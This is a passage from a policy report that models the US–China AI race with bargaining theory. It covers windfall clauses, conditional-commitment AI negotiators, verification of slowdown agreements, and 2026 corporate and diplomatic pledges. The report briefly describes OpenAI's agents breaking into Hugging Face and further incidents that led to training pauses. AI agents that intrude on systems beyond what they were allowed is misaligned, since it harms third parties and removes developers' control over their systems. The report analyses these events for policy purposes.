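The 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear programme was a much greater escalation. The war lasted 12 days, and it is still unclear how long the attack delayed the programme. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Inspectors also lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, so the attackers knew less about the programme than they had before.

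Delays of this length would matter more in AI. A country four months ahead that suffered a six-month delay would be two months behind, and would then have its own reason to sabotage the new leader. The two sides might repeatedly disable each other's projects, which is roughly the stand-off that MAIM describes, or one might decide that sabotage was no longer enough.

None of the targets in the table had nuclear weapons, so the attackers could expect retaliation to be painful but bearable. The United States and China could not expect that of each other. States have also let programmes go ahead when an attack looked too dangerous. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. The record shows that states will use force against a weaker opponent's programme, but it gives little reason to expect more than covert sabotage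 between nuclear powers.

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The bombing suggests how a preventive attack on an AI project might happen, although it was not one itself. Delaney notes that a strike on American AI facilities would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

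### Making an attack less attractive

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive a rival's lead instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

In the bargaining model, better defences lower p′, the rising state's chance of winning later. If they lower it from 0.95 to 0.7, the left side of the condition falls from 0.40 to 0.165. B, the declining state, would then no longer start a war that costs each state 0.1 a year, though it would have done so at 0.95. B doesn't have to trust the rising state's promises, because better defences leave it less vulnerable if those promises are broken.

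But Frelinger and Mueller's plan also includes protecting the AI industry, which Hendrycks and Khoja warn against. A state that defends its power grid and nuclear forces has less to fear from a rival's lead, but a leader that makes its AI project harder to sabotage does not reassure its rival, and could convince the rival that it has to attack before the protection is complete.

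## What bargains could replace the race?

Better defences reduce what a state loses by coming second. A deal to share the benefits of AI could do the same and could also remove the reason to hurry. The rivals have something to bargain over because a dangerous race, like a war, destroys value they could have divided.

### The range of possible deals

Suppose control of advanced AI is worth 1 to the winner of a race, and both defeat and ruin are worth 0. Racing carries a 20% chance of ruin, compared with 2% if the rivals make a deal and build the AI carefully. Two equal rivals each expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 from racing. A state that gets a share s of the benefits under a deal expects 0.98s, so it prefers the deal if s is above 0.40/0.98, or about 41%. Its rival also needs 41%, so both prefer a deal to racing if each gets between 41% and 59%. Fearon calls such an interval the bargaining range.

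If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 0.64 from racing and the laggard expects 0.16. Both would then accept a deal that gives the leader between about 65% and 84%. This range is as wide as before because racing still lowers their combined expected value by 0.18 compared with the deal. The range widens as the race becomes more dangerous. For equal rivals, it runs from 48.5% to 51.5% if the risk of ruin is 5%, and from 26% to 74% if the risk is 50%.

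In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose one deal from the range. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the leader's share is s, and the leader and laggard expect d₁ and d₂ from racing, the product is

(0.98s − d₁) × (0.98(1 − s) − d₂).

The two gains add up to 0.18, and their product is largest when they are equal, so each side gets 0.09 more than it expects from racing. Equal rivals get 0.49 each, half the benefits. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, it gets 0.73 and the laggard gets 0.25, or about 74% and 26% of the benefits.

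The leader gets a larger share of a bargain because it has the better alternative to a deal. This gives both sides a reason to improve their positions before they negotiate, so the prospect of a bargain could speed up the race beforehand. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a state that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60% raises its share from 50% to 58%.

### Why the rivals may not reach a deal

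The range of deals that both rivals would accept can disappear if they disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from racing, and no division of 0.98 can give both that much. Fearon argues that rational states with the same information would agree on the odds, so the disagreement must come from something one side knows and the other doesn't. Talking may not resolve it, because each side would get a better deal by overstating its strength.

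Private information can cause a race even if nobody is overconfident. Suppose the laggard is either weak, with a 20% chance of winning, or strong, with a 50% chance. The leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the laggard is strong, and it makes a single offer. Either type of laggard would accept just over 41%, which leaves the leader with about 0.58. Only a weak laggard would accept just over 16%. That offer leaves the leader with about 0.82 if the laggard is weak and 0.40 if the laggard is strong and races, for an average of 0.69. The leader therefore makes the low offer, even though it brings a 30% chance of a race. It would make the higher offer only if it thought the chance of a strong laggard was above 57%.

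A strong laggard could try to prove its strength, but doing so may also expose a weakness. If proof were easy and harmless, every strong laggard would provide it, and the leader would know that one that offered none was weak. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which proof is harmful. Two countries dispute a territory, and one has a weak point in one of two places. If it let its rival's inspectors assess its army, they would also learn where the weak point was, and the rival could attack it. The country therefore refuses the inspection. If the rival thinks the country is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and the country fights if it is strong.

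An AI laboratory that admitted inspectors would likewise expose itself to theft or sabotage. In the single-offer example, a strong laggard has no reason to take that risk. Once the laggard had proved its strength, the leader would offer it just over 41%, which is barely better than racing.

Some prizes are also hard to divide. Two states can split profits in any proportion, but half of a decisive strategic advantage may be worth nothing. Equal rivals will accept an even split only if half the prize is worth at least 41% as much as the whole. A state that mainly wants security and growth might value half the prize well above that threshold, and a state that wants supremacy well below it.

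Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can add money, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell later argued that even an indivisible prize leaves a bargaining range. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) illustrates Powell's point with two countries that award a territory by a draw from a war simulator they both trust. If rivals in an AI race used such a draw, the expected payoff of a leader with an 80% chance of winning would rise from 0.64 to 0.78, and the laggard's would rise from 0.16 to 0.20. But a laggard that lost the draw would get nothing, and could still expect 0.16 from racing.

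Whoever ends up with the AI may also refuse to share it. Under the Nash solution, the leader promises the laggard benefits worth 0.25 to stay out of the race. Racing is worth 0.16 to the laggard, so it should accept only if it thinks the leader is more than 64% likely to keep the promise. Between equal rivals, the one that stands aside needs to be 82% confident. The leader can offer a larger share to make up for the laggard's doubts, but it would then gain more by breaking its word. If the AI gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can punish it for breaking the agreement. This is the same commitment problem that can lead a declining state to attack.

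### Windfall clauses

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Their illustrative threshold is an annual profit of 1% of world output, now more than a trillion dollars. Profits on that scale are unlikely, so signing has a low expected cost, which they argue makes the pledge legal under American corporate law. Their main concerns were unemployment and inequality, but the pledge could also make a race safer.

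Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams give up safety to improve their chance of winning. The winner donates a share τ of the prize to good causes. A number w measures how bad the companies find those donations, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The donations are worth the same to the winner and the losers, so the clause narrows the gap between them. The companies choose their safety levels as if the enmity between them had fallen from e to

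e(1 − τ) / (1 − τw).

Suppose two companies will know each other's capabilities during the race, with µ = 2, enmity e = 0.5 and w = 0.3. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23%. If both pledge to donate half the prize, the risk falls to 14%. If they pledge all of it, the effective enmity and the risk both fall to zero, and each company gets 0.70, compared with 0.58 without a clause. Pledging everything is worthwhile as long as w is below 0.42. A company must therefore value the donations at more than 58% of its own victory, compared with the 50% at which it values a rival's victory.

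Companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk without a clause is 67%, and each company would pledge everything even if it valued the donations only a little more than a sixth as much as winning. Once the companies know who is ahead, a smaller pledge can be enough. Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 without a clause. With w = 0.3, a pledge of about 49% of the prize leads it to choose complete safety, which raises its payoff from 0.6 to 0.85.

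Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would seldom want to withdraw from the pledge during the race, which makes it credible until somebody wins. After that, the winner in the last example could gain about 0.15 by keeping the money, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings. In their version, the pledge also takes effect only if every competitor signs.

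A windfall clause makes the prize easier to divide by turning part of it into money. It doesn't address private information, and it relies on a third party to enforce the pledge, so it suits companies under one government better than rival states. Tan's prize-sharing applies the same idea between states but pays the rival directly.

Benefit-sharing between states usually means giving others access to AI in return for safety commitments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several such proposals. One would certify states that meet international standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Both the promise of access and the threat of trade restrictions give states more reason to sign, which widens the range of deals they would accept. According to the review, access would probably appeal most to states that are not at the forefront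 of AI. A state with a good chance of winning the race would need to be offered much more.

### Stakes and joint projects

Shares in the leader's AI companies would give a rival a fixed fraction of whatever the AI turned out to be worth. The two sides wouldn't have to agree on its value first, though they could still disagree about who would have won the race. The leader's government could also confiscate the shares.

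A rival's stake in computing power is harder to confiscate if the chips are on its own territory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a group of allied states and companies jointly acquire a world-leading cluster and train a frontier model on it. Users could access the model remotely, or the project could transfer its weights to a licensed company or agency in each participating country. A partner that fears exclusion has reason to prefer the transfer, because whoever runs the cluster can cut off remote access but cannot take back weights that the partner already holds and can run on its own chips. However, each extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves.

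That plan is for allies, but others have proposed international laboratories, including a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which could in principle include rivals. A joint project between rivals would address private information and reneging, because the partners would see one another's work and none would finish alone. They would still have to trust that no partner was running a secret project.

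A joint project also strengthens the laggard. Suppose a leader with an 80% chance of winning shares its methods until the two sides are equal, and the laggard then demands new terms. The leader's share under the Nash solution falls from 74% to 50%. The smaller share is worth 0.49 to the leader, less than the 0.64 it expected from racing at the start. Powell describes the same problem in disputes over territory such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where a concession would have changed each side's bargaining power in later disputes. The leader would therefore want its original share guaranteed, but the laggard would have a reason to break the guarantee once it caught up.

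### Guarantees and staged exchange

A leader could also promise to respect the laggard's independence, whatever happens in the race. The two would then no longer have to negotiate over the item that is hardest to divide. Both could also gain from the promise if the laggard values its independence more than the leader values control over the laggard. For example, if the laggard values its independence at 0.3 and the leader values control at 0.1, both would be better off if the laggard gave the leader something worth 0.2 in return for the promise.

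A leader could break a promise to respect a laggard's sovereignty just when it mattered most. The promise is more believable if the laggard keeps the means to defend itself, such as a secure nuclear arsenal, and the leader doesn't try to take them away. A guarantee of sovereignty is therefore partly an agreement about weapons and defences.

Staged exchange reduces how much either side can gain by cheating at any one time. Suppose two laboratories trade safety techniques or test results. A laboratory loses 1 point by giving an item, because it helps a competitor, and gains 2 by receiving one. In a single swap, each side does better by taking the other's item and giving nothing. If they trade one item at a time and stop after the first betrayal, a laboratory that cheats gains an extra 1 in that round but loses a net gain of 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating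 if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round.

*Strategic Information Exchange* (2010), a theoretical paper that is not about AI, describes equilibria in which players who lose something by revealing information do so gradually and without a fixed end. The later disclosures serve only to compensate players for their losses from the earlier ones. Cooperation would break down if both sides knew which round was the last, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

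When rivals in an AI race exchange things in stages, one stage might be worth more than all the later ones combined. A laboratory that received the last method it needed to build superintelligence would have little reason to give anything back. Staged exchange is therefore better suited to building trust early in a race than to settling who controls the final system.

### Bargaining through AI systems

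In a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton considers whether AI systems could bargain more successfully than people do. A government could in principle let a rival inspect the code of the AI that negotiates for it, which it can't do with its leaders' minds. The AI might also be able to modify itself so that it had to keep a promise.

These abilities could solve even a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If state A promises unconditionally to restrain, state B does best by racing. But each state could instead hand its decision to a program that can read the other state's program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described one that restrains if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. When both states submit this program, both restrain. With the payoffs in the report's first table, each state gets 3, and a state that submitted a different program would get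 at most 2.

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of making one's choice depend on the other side's at least to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1956. Nigel Howard applied it to the prisoner's dilemma in 1971, but let only one player at a time condition its choice on the other's. If both do so, the choices seem to depend on each other in an endless loop. Tennenholtz's program avoids this loop by comparing the other program's code with its own instead of predicting the other's decision.

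A better ability to commit also makes threats more credible. Normally, if a threat fails, the state that made it has no reason to carry it out, since doing so would hurt that state and achieve nothing. An AI that could not back down would make the rival take the threat seriously. Clifton warns of "commitment races", in which each side hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does. This is a game of chicken, and if both commit at about the same time, both carry out their threats. Transparency could help by letting a state spot its rival's preparations, but it could also do harm, because a commitment is useful only if the rival can see it.

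One remedy is for each side to commit to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split. If both calculate the split with the same bargaining solution and the same numbers, neither carries out its threat. Clifton admits that this is brittle. Suppose the leader's system is committed to an 80% share for the leader, because that is the leader's chance of winning, while the laggard's system is committed to the Nash solution, which gives the leader 74%. Both splits are better for both sides than racing, but the two systems would still start a race over six percentage points. Committing to a negotiating procedure instead of a particular split would leave more room to adjust.

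*Boomerang*, a proposal on an online forum, would delay when commitments become binding. During the delay, each participant could see what the others had done and then confirm or withdraw its own commitment. Clifton also describes "surrogate goals", where a state's AI would credibly adopt a goal that the state does not really care about and that is slightly easier for a rival to threaten. If the rival carried out its threat, it would destroy something of no value to the state.

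DiGiovanni and Clifton extend conditional commitment to games with private information. Each player submits a device that determines what the player reveals and does, depending on the other players' devices. If all the devices match an agreed set, the players share their information and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits something else, the others reveal nothing to it and punish it. The strong laggard's device would reveal its strength only to a leader whose own device ruled out theft and sabotage and committed the leader to an even split. Both would then get 0.49 instead of the 0.40 they expect from racing.

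Devices that let players disclose private information conditionally can provably support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. These outcomes include efficient ones, in which no player could do better without another doing worse. In earlier work without conditional disclosure, an outcome also had to give players no reason to lie about their private information, which sometimes ruled out all the efficient outcomes.

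The devices in the proof cooperate only with an exact match, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also design a program that can cooperate with different programs. It simulates the other program to see whether that program would cooperate. To stop the two from simulating each other forever, it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. If that probability is 1%, a cheater can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

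These results assume that everyone starts with the same view of how likely each type of rival is, that no one can fake a disclosure, and that each side can verify that the device it has read controls the other side's actions. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have this much transparency and power to commit. Reading a rival's code might also expose the secrets that the device is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the two AIs could inspect each other inside a sealed computer, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything the other side had refused to disclose. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also cautions that revealing source code may be impractical and that separately built devices may be incompatible.

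The proof also assumes that the rivals have already agreed on a plan. In the earlier example, any split between 65% and 84% could be part of an equilibrium, so they would still have to choose one. A device must also continue to bind its owner after the AI exists. If a government could switch off its negotiating system, or replace it with a more capable one not bound by the agreement, it could renege as easily as on an ordinary promise.

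## Can promises to slow down be checked and kept?

Rivals who don't trust each other can still keep an agreement to slow down, as long as each would discover a breach in time to do something about it. The condition is

time to detect + time to respond < time a cheater needs to gain a decisive lead.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited how much uranium the country could enrich and store. The aim was to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb, which arms-control negotiators call the breakout time, from two or three months to at least a year. A longer breakout time gives other countries more time to detect a breach and respond. In AI, they might respond by resuming their own programmes, cutting off the cheater's chip supply or sabotaging its data centres.

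### How long a secret project stays hidden

Nobody can predict exactly how long detection will take, so an agreement can meet the condition only with some probability. Suppose the other powers have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. The chance that it stays hidden for n months is 0.8ⁿ, which is 7% for a twelve-month project and 51% for a three-month one.

The others must discover a project early enough to respond. If a response takes two months, they have ten months to discover the twelve-month project, and the chance that they fail is 11%. That chance rises to 80% for the three-month project, which they must discover in its first month.

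Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the chance of failure times the penalty. With an 11% chance of success, a penalty about an eighth as large as the gain is enough to deter cheating. With an 80% chance, the penalty must be four times the gain. If the gain is a decisive strategic advantage, it is hard to think of a penalty that large short of nuclear war.

Faster AI progress therefore weakens any agreement. If progress became four times as fast, the twelve-month project would take three months. To keep the project's chance of staying hidden at 7%, inspectors would have to raise their monthly chance of detecting it from 20% to 59%. Governments would also have to respond in two weeks instead of two months.

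More efficient training makes cheating easier in another way. Suppose a cheater needs 30,000 chips when the agreement begins, that this number falls by two-thirds each year, in line with the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and that the monthly chance of detection is proportional to the number of chips:

| Years after signing | Chips a cheater needs | Monthly chance of detection | Chance that a twelve-month project stays hidden |
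|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 30,000 | 20% | 7% |
| **1** | 10,000 | 6.7% | 44% |
| **2** | 3,300 | 2.2% | 76% |

The parties could lower the permitted number of chips every year, but the agreement would then cover more and more ordinary users. They could also restrict research into better algorithms, so that the limit could fall more slowly. But a small team can do some of this research without a large data centre, which makes it harder to detect.

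### What inspectors could watch

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) identifies ten ways to check compliance and groups them by the circumstances in which a state could use them. A state could use some, such as satellite surveillance, without the other side's cooperation, but would need its permission for others, such as inspections.

| | What it can show | How a cheater could avoid it | Readiness |
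|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | How many advanced chips a country has bought | Smuggle them or rent them abroad | Sales records exist, but chips that securely report their own use need more development |
| **Data centres** | Where a large project could run | Spread the work over small or hidden sites | Satellites can find large sites now, but inspectors need permission to enter |
| **Power** | Whether a site uses more electricity than its stated purpose requires | Generate power on site or build next to heavy industry | Usable now, but ambiguous |
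| **Training runs** | What the chips are computing | Disguise a run or split it up | Least ready |
| **Staff** | Plans and algorithms that satellites can't see | Tell only a few people | Usable now, but dependent on people who are willing to talk |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical methods of verification are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. If governments were willing to let inspectors in, they would not have to wait for better technology before making an agreement.

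*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 verification mechanisms and points out that a regime is only as robust as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of finding a hidden data centre but only a 30% chance of noticing a forbidden training run in one they know about. A cheater would use the known data centre and face only a 30% chance of being caught.

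The report proposes arranging the mechanisms in six layers, each of which covers every part of the job. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a breach, and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. A cheater who understood all three might find a way to make them fail together, so the true figure could be lower.

Testing only the products a company sells is not enough, because a developer could obey every rule on public releases and still use a more capable model internally for cyberattacks or unsafe research. Internal use matters most in a race because it is how AI would speed up the development of its successor.

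American export controls give some idea of how hard it is to track chips. According to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of them arrived and a register missed 2%, about 18,000 chips would be unaccounted for, more than the cheater in the example needs after one year.

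According to the same article, a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought advanced Nvidia chips in October 2026, although it was on an American blacklist. Reuters reported the purchase the next month. That was quick, but the university already had the chips. The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, has moved more slowly. American authorities began investigating the company for suspected smuggling in 2024.

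A count of the chips inside a country also doesn't show who is using them. Chinese companies trained models on American chips rented in Southeast Asian data centres until the United States tightened its rules in late 2026, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI, *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Inspectors would therefore need customer records as well as a register of chips.

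### False alarms and exposed secrets

Suppose two states each have a 2% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. If one false alarm ends the agreement, as it would under a grim trigger strategy, the agreement has only a 23% chance of lasting three years even if nobody cheats.

The states could agree to act only when two independent methods raise the alarm in the same month. If each method has a 2% false-alarm rate, the agreement's chance of lasting three years rises to 97%. But if each method has a 20% chance of detecting a real breach, the chance that both detect it in a given month is only 4%, and a twelve-month project has a 61% chance of staying hidden.

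Inspecting after a single alarm is usually better than retaliating. If an inspection takes a month and always finds the truth, the chance of acting too late against a twelve-month project rises only from 11% to 13%. Against a three-month project, the inspection and the two-month response would together take as long as the project itself, so a government would have to act on the unconfirmed alarm or give up on stopping the project.

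Inspections also expose a project to theft and sabotage. Less intrusive methods exist in theory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines one in which analog sensors on a chip could in principle show how much computing the chip has done without revealing the model.

The verification methods that are ready to use tend to expose the most sensitive information. A state with valuable secrets therefore has a reason to wait for better technology, but while it waits, training becomes more efficient and cheating becomes harder to detect.

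### Would anyone punish a cheater?

In most of the models so far, a state's best reply to a rival that races is to race too, so the threat to resume racing is credible. But resuming the race may not punish a cheater much, because a cheater with a long enough head start might prefer racing to the agreement.

A quick response also requires chips and research teams that are ready to restart. If both sides keep theirs ready, a cheater can also break out quickly. If they dismantle their largest data centres, breakout takes longer for both, but hidden chips give a state a larger advantage. How much they should dismantle therefore depends on how well inspectors can find what a state has not declared.

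Trade penalties could hurt a cheater more, but they also hurt companies in the country that imposes them, which can affect enforcement. Khaleej Times reports that in early 2026 the Commerce Department showed Nvidia the conditions it planned to attach to chip sales to China. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views, and an Nvidia lawyer passed these on to American officials. It is not clear whether the department changed anything in response, and it says that discussing conditions with licence applicants is normal practice. Still, both the seller and the buyers had reason to ask for weaker conditions, and sellers would have the same reason to ask for weaker penalties in a future agreement.

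The target may also see a penalty as aggression. China called the restrictions on rented chips "economic coercion". An agreement that specified the penalty in advance would make this complaint less convincing to third countries, whose help the punisher might need.

### Promises that cost something

A promise is more believable if a state that planned to break it would not have made it. Political scientists use the term "costly signal" for an action that distinguishes such a state from one that intends to keep its word. Fearon distinguishes signals that hurt a state immediately, such as closing a data centre, from those that hurt it only if it breaks its word, for example by causing a scandal at home.

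An immediate sacrifice shows that a state's promise to slow down is sincere only if a cheater would be unwilling to make it. Suppose a rival will slow down if it believes the promise. An honest state gains 5 from this, and a cheater gains 8 because it can pull ahead. The cheater would then accept any loss that the honest state would accept to be believed. Admitting inspectors is a better signal because the cheater loses more from it. The honest state might lose 1 because some of its secrets are exposed, while the cheater might lose 9 because the inspectors would probably find its secret project, so only the honest state would let them in.

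### What companies promised in 2026

Companies and governments made several promises about AI in 2026, and most of them would have been cheap to break:

| | Unilateral or joint | Conditional on rivals | Verifiable by rivals | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's revised pause policy (February)** | Unilateral | Yes, on Anthropic's lead | Hardly | Reputation |
| **OpenAI's pauses (August and September)** | Unilateral | No | Hardly | Reputation |
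| **Outside evaluators inside companies (September)** | Unilateral, then matched | Not formally | Partly | Reputation |
| **White House Accord (September)** | Joint | Not on its reported terms | Partly, through auditors | Reputation, but no legal penalty |
| **US–China incident channel (September)** | Joint | Both sides take part | Not yet | No announced penalty |
| **US–China understanding on military AI (November)** | Joint | Both sides take part | No announced method | No announced penalty |

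In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The change also shows the weakness of a unilateral pledge, because the company that made the rule could rewrite it when it became too burdensome.

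Anthropic at least changed its policy in public. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team. The figure was precise, but outsiders couldn't check whether the team received it because only OpenAI could see the accounts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a May 2024 press report that OpenAI never kept the promise.

In July, employees of rival AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can't bind their employers, so the statement isn't a corporate promise that rivals could check. It may still help with verification, because people who publicly support a slower pace might be more willing to report a company that secretly broke an agreement.

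After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI slowed down by pausing some training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. The Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

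These delays were presumably expensive, so they are better evidence of concern than a statement would be. But OpenAI was reacting to failures of its own systems and did not make the delays depend on what its rivals did. The delays show that a developer will stop when it can't control its own AI, but they show much less about whether it would hold back a system that seemed safe because a competitor had agreed to do the same.

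On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies give outside evaluators a permanent place inside their organisations, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

Of the companies' promises, this comes closest to reciprocal restraint, but OpenAI matched only the monitoring, not a slower pace. Monitoring is a sensible place to start. A company with something to hide has more to lose from resident evaluators than an honest one does, so admitting them helps signal honesty. The signal's value to rivals depends on whether the evaluators can see internal models and publish their findings without the company's approval.

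On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. All six companies are American, so even full compliance would not address the fear that China will pull ahead.

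### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026".

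Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in mid-November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what these would be, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a separate formal dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. In early December it remained unclear whether the dialogue had taken place.

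According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is still technically involved.

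The incident channel is closer to a working mechanism, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments have not said who will staff it or what will follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天, also calls for deadlines and for consequences if a government fails to report.

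Such deadlines would have to allow for the time a developer takes to discover an incident. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and that it found only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If a developer needs a week to learn what its own systems did, its government can't warn a rival any sooner.

The channel could help with false alarms. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A telephone call alone would not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Logs and access to the developer's engineers would be more convincing because they are harder to fake, but providing them would expose secrets.

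Dialogue can also create common knowledge of the risks, which private study can't. Common knowledge means that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until the powers build ways to coordinate on that basis. Two governments that are separately worried about AI may still race if neither is sure the other is worried. Bessent said he expected the November talks to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. If both sides used similar tests and showed each other some of the results, each could better judge how dangerous the other thought its own systems were.

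An agreement to slow down is much further away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for Trump to approve talks. But the lead also makes a treaty harder to negotiate. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. A limit on training would keep China behind, so it would probably want something in return, such as access to the chips that the United States now restricts.

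## What changes with more than two AI powers?

Even if the United States and China agreed to slow down, their treaty would not bind any other state, and the companies in each country would still compete with one another. Most models of AI races so far have only two players. Extra players usually make restraint harder, but weaker powers can also combine against a leader.

### An evolutionary race

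*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race among many developers, some safe and some unsafe. The developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, rather than working out an equilibrium.

A race ends when a developer completes W steps of development. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and completes s steps per round, where s > 1. In each round the developers share a benefit b, such as income from early products, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers that finish together split it. An unsafe developer also runs a risk p of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

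Suppose the prize is so large and so near that little else matters, with B = 10,000, W = 100 and s = 1.5. Two safe developers each win half the prize after 100 rounds, or 50 per round. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds, so each wins 75 per round if it avoids disaster. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, or 150 per round, and the safe one gets almost nothing. With a 60% risk of disaster, the average payoffs to the developer choosing the row are:

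| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so unsafe development spreads although everyone would earn more if all were safe. In general, developers do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safety spreads without help only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. In the example, a safe developer averages 25 against such a mix and an unsafe one averages 112.5 × (1 − p). The general condition is

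p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Safety spreads by itself above 78% but needs regulation between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers earn more when all of them are unsafe, so Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety would do harm.

Within the range that needs regulation, the race is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67% and a coordination game from 67% to 78%. In the coordination game, a developer that was confident its rival would choose safety would do the same, so a credible assurance might be enough.

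The claim that regulation can do harm is based only on the developers' payoffs. At a risk of 20%, a developer in an unsafe pair earns 60 instead of 50. If its disaster would also do the public more than 50 units of harm, the expected public harm exceeds the developer's gain of 10. Han and colleagues also test a version in which a disaster hurts the safe rival. The thresholds in a short race stay the same, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has little left to lose.

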